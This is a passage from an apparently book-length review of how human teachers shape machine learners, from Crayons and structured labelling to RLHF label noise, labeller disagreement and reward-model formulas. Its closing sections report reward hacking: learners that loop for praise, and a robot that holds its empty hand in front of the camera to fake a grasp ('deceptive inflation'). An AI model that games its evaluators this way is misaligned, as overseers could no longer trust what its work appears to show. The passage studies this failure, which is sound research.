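The loop works only if retraining takes no more than about three seconds, and a user could easily paint 100,000 pixels, each with about 175 features. To keep retraining fast, Fails and Olsen chose decision trees, like those that flew the simulated aircraft, and simplified how the program built them. The usual method tests every possible dividing line for each feature, such as every level of redness that might separate skin from background. Crayons tested only those in the middle fifth of the values. This made the trees somewhat worse at learning, but users reached a good classifier sooner because they could correct mistakes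 faster. Fails and Olsen wrote that their aim was "optimizing designer judgment rather than classifier predictions".

Five people with brief training worked on four problems until their classifiers agreed with a careful hand classification on 98% of pixels.

| Problem | Fastest | Slowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 3:28 | 7:00 | 5:20 |
| Paper cards on a table | 1:25 | 3:35 | 2:30 |
| Robot car on a carpet | 0:27 | 1:28 | 1:02 |
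| Laser spot | 0:11 | 1:56 | 0:39 |

The times are in minutes and seconds. They are impressive for the skin problem, but the 98% target is a poor test for the laser spot. Crayons worked with images of 320 by 240 pixels, and 2% of that is 1,536 pixels, or a square about 39 pixels wide. A laser spot is usually much smaller, so a classifier that labelled every pixel as background could have met the target.

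People who painted a little, looked at the result and painted again finished sooner than those who painted a lot between rounds. Four of the five said they mainly looked for what the program was getting right and wrong. Their later examples therefore came from the program's mistakes, as in DAgger seven years later. Some people painted carelessly and still got a good classifier, though Fails and Olsen thought carelessness could do harm.

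### Changing the examples, or the goal

Crayons users could already recognise a hand, so the program's output affected only their choice of where to paint. In more open-ended tasks, the output can also change what the teacher is trying to achieve. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes this in Wekinator, a system by Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman for making musical instruments that respond to gestures. The user records pairs of gestures and sounds, such as a raised arm with a high note, and a neural network works out the sounds for the positions in between. She then plays the instrument and decides whether she likes it.

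Students who used Wekinator in a course learned to notice noise in their examples and to give clearer ones. Some also adjusted their goals to suit what the program could do. A professional cellist training a program to recognize her gestures discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. Her inconsistency explained at least part of what might have looked like a fault in the program.

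A musician who trains a program as an instrument may be just as happy with a different instrument from the one she had in mind. It would be dangerous for someone training a program to screen X-rays to change the goal in the same way, because that goal should not depend on what is easy to learn. Both might say they were satisfied, so a teacher's satisfaction alone doesn't show whether the learner has met the original goal.

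Teachers' next choices also depend on how they see the learner's progress. CueFlik let people teach a program a visual category by choosing images that did or didn't belong to it. In one study, some users saw all the images ranked by how well they matched, while others saw only the best and worst matches. The second group could judge the program faster and trained significantly better models. In *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (2010), Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues then gave users a history of their models and ways to undo their choices. Users readily revised their earlier choices, and one said that working without these tools "felt a little like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key". With the tools, users reached better models in the same amount of time.

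### Concept evolution

Someone labeling web pages as "about cats" or "not about cats" may decide that a page about lions doesn't count. Forty pages later, after seeing several on big cats, she may start to think that lions should count. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) named this change in a teacher's idea of a category "concept evolution".

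*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports a study of how often people's labels shift. Nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they agreed with their own earlier labels 81.7% of the time and changed their minds on about 37 pages each, even though they knew how much inconsistent labels can harm a learner.

Careless slips could also produce 37 changes, so the researchers tested whether the changes were lopsided. If a person slips equally often in both sessions, about as many pages should move into the category as out of it. With a pages moving in and b moving out, the simplest version of the test computes

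(a − b)² / (a + b)

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If 20 pages moved in and 17 moved out, the result would be 9/37, or 0.24, which is consistent with slips. If 27 moved in and 10 moved out, it would be 289/37, or 7.8, and the person's idea of the category has probably widened. Six of the nine experts changed their labels significantly by a test of this kind. The other three may still have changed their concepts, because if someone starts including lions and stops including cat posters, the additions and removals can balance.

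Averaging labels doesn't solve the problem of concept evolution. Suppose a teacher labels ten pages about lions while she thinks lions fall outside the concept, and ten more after she has changed her mind. The learner gets ten negative and ten positive labels, so it treats lions as equally likely to belong or not, although every label was correct by her standards at the time. More labels under the new concept would eventually outweigh the old ones, but it would be quicker for her to change the first ten.

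Kulesza and colleagues built a tool that makes it easy for a teacher to revise earlier labels. She still sorts pages into "cat" and "not cat", but within each category she can create named groups, such as "lions", "blogs" or "cat posters". The groups help her remember what she decided about earlier cases. If she changes her mind about lions, she can move the whole group to the other category. She can also merge or split groups. An assisted version suggests a group for each new page and shows similar pages to help her decide.

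The research included five experiments, one of them a controlled laboratory study. People who used structured labelling revised their labels significantly more often than people who sorted pages in the usual way. They also labelled more consistently and preferred structured labelling. The extra revisions fit the idea that people who sorted in the usual way also had second thoughts but found them too hard to act on.

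Amershi's list of benefits doesn't include speed, and sorting pages into groups is extra work. Helping people judge consistently can slow them down, as *FARPLS* (2024) found with a different task, comparing pairs of robot movements. Its interface helps people make the comparisons and suggests a break if their answers become inconsistent. The average consistency score was 0.89, compared with 0.79 for a plain interface, but people took significantly longer than the roughly 22 minutes spent with the plain interface.

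### Did the teacher learn, or did the examples sway her?

People who grade the outputs of language models change their minds in a similar way. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour better. In August 2026, *Who's Keeping Score?* criticized several automated grading tools for requiring users to state all their criteria at the start.

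The study also found that people had given a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. This kind of consistency makes the labels worse. A learner would do better if its teacher followed her new judgement and corrected her old labels, as structured labelling allows.

A teacher's later judgements may not be better than her earlier ones. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), domain experts and lay users gave criteria before and after they saw outputs. Some themes became less common after they saw the outputs, perhaps because those outputs narrowed their attention. The paper therefore raises the question of how much of the drift is genuine and how much is a response to the particular outputs. Later labels should replace earlier ones if the teacher has found out what she wants, but not if a run of long-winded answers has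 merely made her impatient with length. One way to separate the two would be to show different outputs to two groups of teachers and see whether their criteria converge.

### The Calendar Apprentice

A teacher's choices can also change when her circumstances change. *Experience with a Learning Personal Assistant* (1994) describes the Calendar Apprentice, which Tom Mitchell and his colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1990s. When the user added a meeting to her calendar, the program suggested details such as its length and location. She accepted each suggestion or entered something else, and her final choice became a labelled example, so she taught the program by keeping her calendar. Each night it learned new rules from recent meetings.

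The program's accuracy rose and fell with the academic year instead of climbing steadily towards a ceiling. It was lowest around the start of a new semester, when the user's timetable had changed but the rules still reflected the old one, and it recovered as meetings from the new semester accumulated.

How quickly such a program recovers depends on how far back its training examples go. Suppose it learns from the latest 100 meetings and the user has 10 a week. Three weeks into the semester, 70 of the 100 still come from the old timetable, and the last of these drop out after week ten. If it used only the latest 20, it would be up to date in two weeks, but 20 examples are very few for learning about students, committees and visitors separately. Averaging over more lessons makes a learner less easily misled by the teacher's mistakes but slower to adapt to a real change.

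Learning from accepted suggestions carries a further risk. A user who would have chosen 45 minutes may accept a suggestion of 60 because it is good enough. The program then counts that choice as evidence for 60 and becomes more likely to suggest it again.

### Learners that ask questions

The Calendar Apprentice learned from the meetings its user scheduled, and Crayons learned from the strokes its user painted. A learner can also choose which examples it gets labelled, an approach called active learning. Researchers in this field often call the person who provides the labels an "oracle", and assume that the oracle will answer any number of questions. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz tried active learning with ordinary people teaching a robot called Simon.

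The robot Simon sat at a table with 24 paper shapes that differed in colour, shape and size. The teacher put one shape above another and told Simon whether the pair was an example of a concept such as "snowman", a small circle above a large one. She could also test Simon by asking, "Is this a snowman?" There were four concepts to teach and 552 possible pairs.

The robot kept a version space that tolerated wrong labels better than the one in the arch lesson. It ranked possible concepts by how many labels each one fitted and kept those with the highest score, so a wrong label did not permanently rule out the right concept. It then looked for the example that came closest to splitting these concepts evenly. In a simplified case with single shapes, suppose the teacher says that a small red circle belongs to the concept. Seven concepts fit: red, small, circle, the three pairs of these, and all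 three together. A small green circle would be a good question, because the four concepts that require red exclude it and the other three include it. Whatever the teacher answers, three or four concepts drop out.

The robot Simon could not speak, so it asked for shapes with gestures. To ask for a small red circle in the bottom position, it pointed at the bottom shape, looked towards the small circles and lit its ears red. Of the seven people who saw these gestures, five misunderstood them, and some thought the red ears meant the robot was angry. Two other people taught a version that did not ask for anything.

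| Teachers | Number | Accuracy of concepts | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the questions | 2 | 94% | 20 |
| Had a robot that asked nothing | 2 | 80% | 25 |
| Misunderstood the questions | 5 | 71% | 32 |

With nine people, none of the differences is statistically significant. The people who understood the gestures might have been better teachers anyway. The most likely explanation for the poor results in the last row is that these people relied on the robot to keep track of the lesson without knowing what it was asking for. About 30% of their examples taught the robot nothing new, compared with 16% among those whose robot asked nothing.

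People weren't content to answer the robot's questions, even good ones. One of the two who understood Simon followed every request and taught all four concepts perfectly, but he stopped keeping track of what the robot knew. When it ran out of questions, he was sceptical and added examples of his own just in case. The other wanted to "disobey" the robot and sometimes gave in out of "pity". The people whose robot asked no questions wished that it would, or that they could ask it what it didn't understand.

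A later study by the same three researchers, which Amershi and colleagues summarize, compared a robot that asked questions constantly with two that asked only occasionally. People found the constant questions annoying and one-sided, and some said they would "turn their brain off". Of the other two robots, one asked only when the teacher's own examples were not very useful, and the other only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?" Both learned as fast as the robot that asked constantly, and people preferred them to it. Of these two, people preferred the one that let them decide when it could ask.

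The people in the studies of Simon were teaching a robot face to face, so those studies don't show that paid labellers would refuse a stream of questions. Paid labellers answer questions for long periods as a job, and active learning has worked well with them. But people who stop thinking about what they are teaching could be a problem in any setting.

### "Power to the People"

In *Power to the People*, Saleema Amershi, Maya Cakmak, Bradley Knox and Todd Kulesza review a field that includes their own experiments on teachers. Amershi had worked on CueFlik, Cakmak on Simon, and Knox on TAMER. Kulesza, who led the work on structured labelling, had also studied people using a music recommender and a text classifier. The paper draws general conclusions about how people teach, but the amount of evidence for each varies.

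| Generalisation | Evidence in the review |
|---|---|
| Teachers change their input after seeing the learner's output | Studies of Crayons and Wekinator |
| People praise more than they blame | Studies by two research groups |
| People dislike a constant stream of questions | Two studies, with a robot and a film recommender |
| People want to show or guide as well as judge | Two studies, with Sophie's Kitchen and a simulated drone |
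| A better display of examples leads to better models | Two studies, both of CueFlik |
| Being able to undo choices leads to better models | One study, of CueFlik |
| People want to give more than labels | One study of email sorting, with some support from others |
| People are happier with a learner they understand | One study, of a music recommender |
| The right information helps people label accurately | Two studies by one pair of researchers |

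The conclusions in the first four rows are the safest, because different teams reached them with different systems. In the drone study, a person played the learner, and users could teach by demonstration, by feedback or by giving examples of a concept. None taught by feedback alone, and they generally used it after another method. This supports what Thomaz found with Sophie, but in a setting where users could give guidance without misusing a reward.

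The email study is weaker evidence. People looked at paper mock-ups of a program's explanations and made about 500 suggestions for correcting its mistakes, such as giving a word more weight. This shows what people would like to tell a learner, but not whether the learner would improve. When a later study let people adjust the words that a text classifier relied on, most made it more accurate, but all had difficulties, partly because there were thousands of words to choose from and changing one could affect apparently unrelated messages.

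People labelled most accurately when they saw an item's context and the learner's guess but, surprisingly, not how uncertain the learner was. Seeing the guess could also lead a teacher to repeat the learner's mistakes, so the benefit probably depends on how good the guesses are.

Amershi and colleagues also noticed that researchers in different fields were studying the same process under different names, among them "relevance feedback", "programming by demonstration" and "socially guided machine learning". They warned in 2014 that this could lead people to duplicate existing work.

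## Inconsistent and mistaken teachers, before RLHF and in it

Teachers may label the same case differently because they made careless mistakes, changed their minds or disagreed with one another. They may also all agree on a wrong label. Researchers encountered each of these problems before RLHF.

| Fault | Where it appeared before RLHF | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Pilots whose clones flew more smoothly than they did | More examples, and averaging |
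| Change over time | People whose idea of "about cats" shifted as they labelled | Letting the teacher revise old labels |
| Disagreement between people | Cobot's users, who had different tastes | A separate learner for each person or group |
| Shared error | Backgammon experts who nearly all slotted | A check that doesn't rely on the same teachers |

A set of RLHF comparisons can contain all four, usually with nothing to mark which is which.

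### Random slips

Samuel expected scattered mistakes in the book moves to do little harm if there were enough moves, and the clean-up effect later supported this. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) worked out how many examples are needed to learn despite such mistakes. Their example is a customs officer who searches every traveller for a while, then settles on a rule for recognising smugglers by sight. Some searches give the wrong result because the officer misses a hidden package or someone has planted contraband on an innocent traveller.

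If searches never failed, the officer could discard any rule that a single traveller contradicted, as in the arch lesson. With faulty searches he would soon discard the right rule, so he should instead keep the rule that disagrees with the fewest results. Suppose each search gives the wrong result with probability e. The right rule then disagrees with a share e of the results. A rule that misjudges a share d of travellers disagrees with

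d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + d(1 − 2e)

The first term covers travellers whom the rule misjudges and the search gets right, and the second covers travellers whom the rule judges correctly and the search gets wrong. If searches never fail, a rule that misjudges 20% of travellers disagrees with 20% of the results and the right rule disagrees with none, a gap of 20 percentage points. If 30% of searches fail, the two rules disagree with 38% and 30% of the results, a gap of 8 points. If 40% fail, the gap is 4 points.

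Halving a gap means that it takes about four times as many examples to detect it reliably. The number of examples therefore grows in proportion to

1 / (1 − 2e)²

If 30% of the labels are wrong, a method needs 6.25 times as many examples as it would with perfect labels, and if 40% are wrong, it needs 25 times as many. At 50%, the labels contain no information, so no number of them is enough. The officer doesn't have to know the error rate in advance, because it can be estimated from how often the best rule disagrees with the labels.

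This result requires mistakes that are independent and equally likely in every case. Angluin and Laird show that a learner can otherwise settle on a wrong rule. In terms of their customs example, suppose there are two kinds of traveller and both always smuggle. The rarer kind makes up 10% of the traffic. Searches miss the contraband 60% of the time for the rarer kind and 48% for the other. The true rule, that everyone smuggles, disagrees with 49.2% of the results. A rule that clears the rarer kind disagrees with only 47.2%, so the officer adopts it, and further searches make him more confident in the wrong rule.

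Deliberate errors are worse than random ones. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Kearns and Li that if an adversary controls 20% of the examples, no learner can be sure of finding a rule that is right 80% of the time. With random errors in 40% of the examples, a learner could still find such a rule but would need more examples.

### Finding a careless rater without an answer key

When several people label the same cases, a developer can combine their labels more accurately than by majority vote. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for medical records, where a patient's true response may be unknown. The method can start by treating the majority's answers as provisionally correct and counting how often each rater disagrees with them. It then estimates the answers again, giving more weight to raters who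 disagreed less, and repeats both steps using the new answers until the estimates settle.

Suppose the current estimates are that Dr A errs 5% of the time and Drs B and C 35% each. Dr A records that a patient has a symptom, and the other two record that he doesn't. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that he has it are

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.35 / 0.65)² ≈ 5.5 to 1

The method therefore gives Dr A's answer a probability of about 85%, even though the majority disagrees. It can also keep separate error rates for patients with and without the symptom, which helps identify a doctor who reports the symptom too readily.

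The doctors' errors can be measured without knowing the right answers, by looking at how often the doctors agree. With these error rates, Dr A would agree with each of the others 63.5% of the time, while B and C would agree with each other only 54.5% of the time. If errors are independent and everyone does better than chance, Dr A must be more accurate than the other two. But if B and C had learned the same wrong sign at the same hospital, they would agree with each other more often, and the method would rate Dr A as the least accurate.

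### The same person three days later

People contradict themselves as well as each other. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The scale included "about the same", so some changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other answer.

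The machine learning experts who labelled pages about cats had been more consistent, at 81.7%. The question of which of two answers is better seems less settled than whether a page is about cats. To deal with the problem, the researchers tested their model only on strong preferences. This removed many unreliable labels, but left only 291 of the 673 pairs in which people had stated a preference.

Some labellers may be inconsistent because they have no view on the question. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same happens in RLHF, especially when labellers judge political neutrality or emotional support. They would give full weight only to stable preferences, and drop or discount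 answers with no view behind them. For preferences that people make up on the spot, they recommend better questions and cautious use of the answers. If the answers reflect a faulty question, they recommend replacing it.

Asking a labeller the same question twice doesn't detect every problem. One labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and each can still answer consistently.

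Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens when developers remove the least consistent raters. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These changes don't show that the verdicts improved. Raters who answer at random pull an average towards the middle of the scale, so removing them can change a verdict even if they favor neither verdict.

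Working conditions might also change many labellers' judgements at once. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that sustained stressful or distressing work alters what labellers reward. They propose a test but have not yet measured an effect. If they are right, averaging labellers' judgements would not remove the effect, because colleagues under the same strain would shift in the same direction.

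### What 73% agreement means

The early papers on RLHF for language models reported how often people agreed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers made the same choice as their labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers choosing between two summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% agreement among the labellers who supplied the training data and 77.3% among a separate group.

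Later figures for agreement are similar and vary with the question. Agreement ranged from about 60% to 74% across the 11 kinds of task in *HREF* (2024). In *RMB* (2024), agreement was 70% on which response was more helpful and 86% on which was less harmful. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life.

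Suppose that all disagreement came from independent random slips, and that every labeller slipped with the same probability e. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

For an agreement of 73%, e is about 0.16, so on this reading each labeller is wrong about one time in six. By Angluin and Laird's factor, these errors only about double the number of comparisons developers need.

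In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers and researchers agreed 72% of the time, and taking the majority vote of three labellers raised the agreement to 77%. If the disagreements came only from slips, and everyone slipped equally often, the majority vote should have raised it to about 78%. This early result fits that explanation well, but the disagreements could have had other causes.

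| Why labellers split 84 to 16 | Share who are wrong | What a large majority vote gives |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone slips 16% of the time | 16% | The right answer |
| 84% like detail and 16% like brevity | 0% | The majority's taste |
| 16% notice a false date and 84% miss it | 84% | The wrong answer |

Two labellers picked at random agree 73% of the time in every row. More labels solve the problem only in the first row, and in the last row they make the wrong answer look more certain. Real comparisons mix all of these cases, and some have no clear favourite. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many ratings of each answer to open-ended questions and found pairs for which people's votes were spread almost evenly across all the options.

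A reward model can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, although *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats its 71.4% agreement rate between experts as a ceiling. If 83% of experts favour the same report in each pair, two experts agree about 72% of the time, but a model that always chose the majority's favourite would match a single expert 83% of the time. The paper's model reached 65.7%, so it has more room for improvement than the paper suggests.

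Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether reward models had learned only the tastes of particular labellers. They trained each model on four groups of labellers and tested it on a fifth. The models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers they had trained on. The labellers evidently had much in common, but they may have shared mistakes as well as good judgement.

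### One reward model for people who disagree

Developers usually fit one reward model to all the labellers' comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what that model learns. They call anything that affects a labeller's choice but is not in the reward model's input "hidden context", which can include the labeller's identity.

Suppose someone tells a chatbot he has failed an exam, and three labellers compare two replies, a joke and some plain advice. The table shows how much each labeller values each reply on a scale from 0 to 10. The labellers never report these numbers.

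| Labeller | Joke | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 6 |
| Ben | 7 | 6 |
| Carla | 0 | 9 |
| Average | 4.7 | 7 |

The joke wins two comparisons out of three. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore scores the joke about 0.69 points higher, and training makes jokes more likely. If the public resembles these three, a third of users get a reply they hate, while the rest get one they like slightly better. The reward model would have learned the same scores if Carla had only mildly preferred the advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons alone.

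Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves most users a little time, but a poorer student may lose far more by not hearing about the grant.

If every pair of replies is compared equally often, the reward model ranks replies by the share of comparisons each one wins. This voting rule, called the Borda count, can go against the majority. With a list of tips and a lecture added to the two replies, Ann and Ben rank the four as joke, advice, tips, lecture, while Carla ranks them as advice, tips, lecture, joke. Each reply now appears in nine comparisons, three for each labeller. The joke wins six and the advice wins seven, so the advice gets the higher score, although Ann and Ben still prefer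 the joke.

So the outcome depends on which other replies are in the data. This also gives labellers a reason to lie. If Ann pretends to like the advice least, the advice wins only five comparisons and the joke comes first again.

Labellers who follow different instructions cause the same problem. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, while a model trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons preferred it 25.1% of the time.

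Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that labellers judged such responses by different standards. Developers can then rate each response by the low end of its range, which penalizes replies like the joke that some people hate. One version cut the 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method did not require information about which instructions each labeller had followed.

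Modelling particular people or groups takes more information. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges developers to publish each labeller's judgements so that others can fit reward models that represent several sets of preferences. The first release of HelpSteer2, another public dataset, gave only the average of the raters' scores, but a later release included the individual scores.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives the reward model a user's own details and past preferences. In a small test, this model correctly predicted 72.8% of the clear choices of people it had not trained on, compared with about 59% for existing reward models and for a language model acting as judge. The same study found that personal information does not always improve an answer. When a language model had ordinary instructions to use the information where relevant, people preferred the personalised answer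 38.7% of the time and the impersonal one 41.9%.

### Mistakes that labellers share

Modelling teachers individually doesn't help when nearly all of them make the same mistake. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They instructed language models to write some answers cautiously and others assertively. One group of crowdworkers marked errors and another rated overall quality, and neither group could see the instructions. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

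The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. Compared with ordinary answers, the crowdworkers reported more errors in cautious ones, while the researchers found fewer. Quality ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), but this alone doesn't show that tone caused the higher ratings, since people may also hear good answers as confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence, although the researchers knew what they were testing.

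These crowdworkers were paying attention. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues planted responses that answered a different prompt, and the crowdworkers rated them below the genuine ones more than 97% of the time. An attention test like this would not have identified the people who trusted a confident tone. The crowdworkers also marked the planted responses as less factual, although answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a response's facts false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first, which then influences their other judgements.

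A factual error also affected the overall rating much less than a refusal to answer did. A refusal is obvious, but finding a false date takes work. An employer who pays for quick overall judgements should therefore expect them to reflect what labellers can notice quickly.

Shared preferences depend on who is judging and how. One might expect labellers always to favour responses that agree with them, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found no such general rule. In HH-RLHF and in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' responses, people often preferred the more validating response. In a third dataset, Community Alignment, they often preferred the less validating one. (What happens when a model trains to win such approval is a separate question.)

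Dawid and Skene's method cannot find a mistake that most labellers share, because it would rate the few who noticed the mistake as unreliable. Testing the finished model with the same labellers won't expose it either, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warned in 2019. Good scores may show only that the model has learned these labellers' quirks. The correction has to come from another source, such as experts with time to look things up or a program that checks the answer. TD-Gammon's games against itself corrected the shared mistake about slotting in backgammon.

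### How people choose between two attempts

A reward model can also misread labellers who are neither careless nor mistaken, if its formula makes a wrong assumption about how they choose. This matters most when people compare stretches of behaviour, such as two clips of a robot. The usual assumption is that people add up the reward in each clip and tend to prefer the clip with the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge instead by regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible:

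regret = best total from the start − (reward in the clip + best total from the end)

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, and it starts five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other, two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so under the usual assumption people should be indifferent. Their regrets differ, however. The best total from the start is −5. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. When regret is used in the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of preferring the first clip is about 98%.

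The two ideas also differ when luck is involved. Buying a lottery ticket and winning is excellent behaviour when judged by total reward, but a poor decision when judged by regret, whatever the result. Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons of routes in a delivery game and found that regret predicted them better than total reward did. Programs that learned from these comparisons also behaved better if they were designed on the assumption that people had judged by regret.

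A program that assumes people judge by total reward, when they actually judge by regret, treats their view of how good each decision was as the reward itself. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this confusion, and COACH addressed a similar one about praise. In most RLHF on language models, the two assumptions are largely equivalent because a labeller compares single complete responses. They could differ when labellers compare long conversations or the work of an agent that takes many steps.

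### Training people to fit the formula

Developers can change the formula to suit people or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a similar delivery game. They showed some people the total reward or the regret of each route, taught others to calculate it, and changed only the question for a third group.

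Showing people the numbers worked for both total reward and regret, with about 40 people in each group. Outside an experiment, nobody has these numbers, because they are what the program is trying to learn. Teaching people the calculation also worked for both, with ten people in each group. Only the training for total reward carried over when people learned in one game and then judged another. People trained to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the effort had tired them.

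Changing the question was the easiest method and had the smallest effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people significantly towards judging by total reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage one way of judging shifted people significantly towards another.

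One objection is that this changes the teacher's answer to suit the learner. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that it changes only how people express what they value. That is plausible in their experiments, because they first taught everyone the game's scoring rules. Someone comparing two condolence letters has no such rules. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right that people often make up their preferences on the spot, the question can help create the preference it is supposed to measure.

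No wording is entirely neutral, so developers can't avoid influencing people. But closer agreement with the formula doesn't show that developers chose the wording well. In one of the experiments, training people to judge by total reward made their answers fit that assumption much better, but the program learned less well from them. Similarly, if labellers had learned always to choose the longer response, their choices would fit a reward model almost perfectly, regardless of the responses' content.

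## Learners that exploit their teachers, before RLHF and in it

Labellers who mistakenly favour long or confident answers do little harm until a model trains on their choices and starts producing more such answers. But learners also depend on their teachers' habits in ways that are harmless or unrelated to approval, and those cases need different remedies.

### Three ways to depend on a teacher's habit

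Some learners use a convention their teachers follow to infer something true about the task. Sierra, for example, relied on textbooks teaching one new subprocedure per lesson.

An accidental shortcut is a habit that happens to fit the lessons as well as the intended task does. ALVINN followed a ditch that always lay on the right of its training road, and gained nothing extra by doing so. Pupils who always borrow from the leftmost column when subtracting have also learned a shortcut of this kind.

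In approval-driven behaviour, the learner gets more reward from a habit than from doing the task. This fully counts as exploitation, and examples include the robots and virtual dogs that kept repeating actions to get praise.

| Relation | Earlier example | Score from using the habit | Effect of more lessons of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed reliance | Sierra's one new subprocedure per lesson | Earned by learning the task | The learner improves at the task |
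| Accidental shortcut | ALVINN's ditch | Same as for the task | The shortcut remains |
| Approval-driven behaviour | Robots that looped for praise | Higher than for the task | The behaviour grows stronger |

Training on a drive in the other direction would have taught ALVINN to ignore the ditch, but more praise from the same teachers would only have strengthened the preference for loops.

The early evidence for this is thin. VanLehn's later experiment cast doubt on whether pupils need the convention that Sierra used. The ditch example comes from one network's mistake on one road. The evidence for approval-driven behaviour is better, since most of the teachers in Knox and Stone's grid experiment gave rewards that made it worthwhile for the robot to repeat a loop. But the tasks were tiny, and anyone watching could see the robot going round in circles. None of these learners won praise by only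 appearing to have done the task.

### A hand in front of the camera

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a robot or a game-playing program. They trained a reward model on the comparisons while training the agent to score well on it. The method could teach behaviour that is hard to specify but easy to recognise. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours.

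Another robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to hold its empty hand in the camera's line of sight so that it looked like a grasp. Suppose that a half-trained robot grasps the object in 2 attempts out of 10 but can position its hand to look like a grasp in 9 out of 10. If people approve of whatever looks like a grasp, the misleading position averages 0.9 approvals per attempt and real grasping averages 0.2. Training then favours the misleading position, even if nothing in the robot represents a camera or a person.

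Christiano and colleagues had already allowed for teacher error. Their reward model assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time, so it predicted

P = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05

Under the ordinary formula, a labeller who picks the wrong clip when the scores differ by 8 points causes a loss of about 8. Here the wrong clip always has a probability of at least 0.05, so the loss can't exceed 3.0 and a single mistake has less influence. This doesn't help with the hand, because anyone looking through that camera would tend to make the same choice.

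OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical paper, uses the term "deceptive inflation" for the general failure, in which the learner's performance looks better than it is. It explores a remedy in which the developers model what the evaluators believe about the scene. For the robot, the developers would take into account that the evaluators couldn't see how far the hand was from the object.

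Christiano and colleagues also found that when they collected all the comparisons before training instead of during it, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score. It kept up rallies that repeated the same movements endlessly. Collecting new comparisons during training gave people a chance to rate such behaviour lower.

### A summariser that copied

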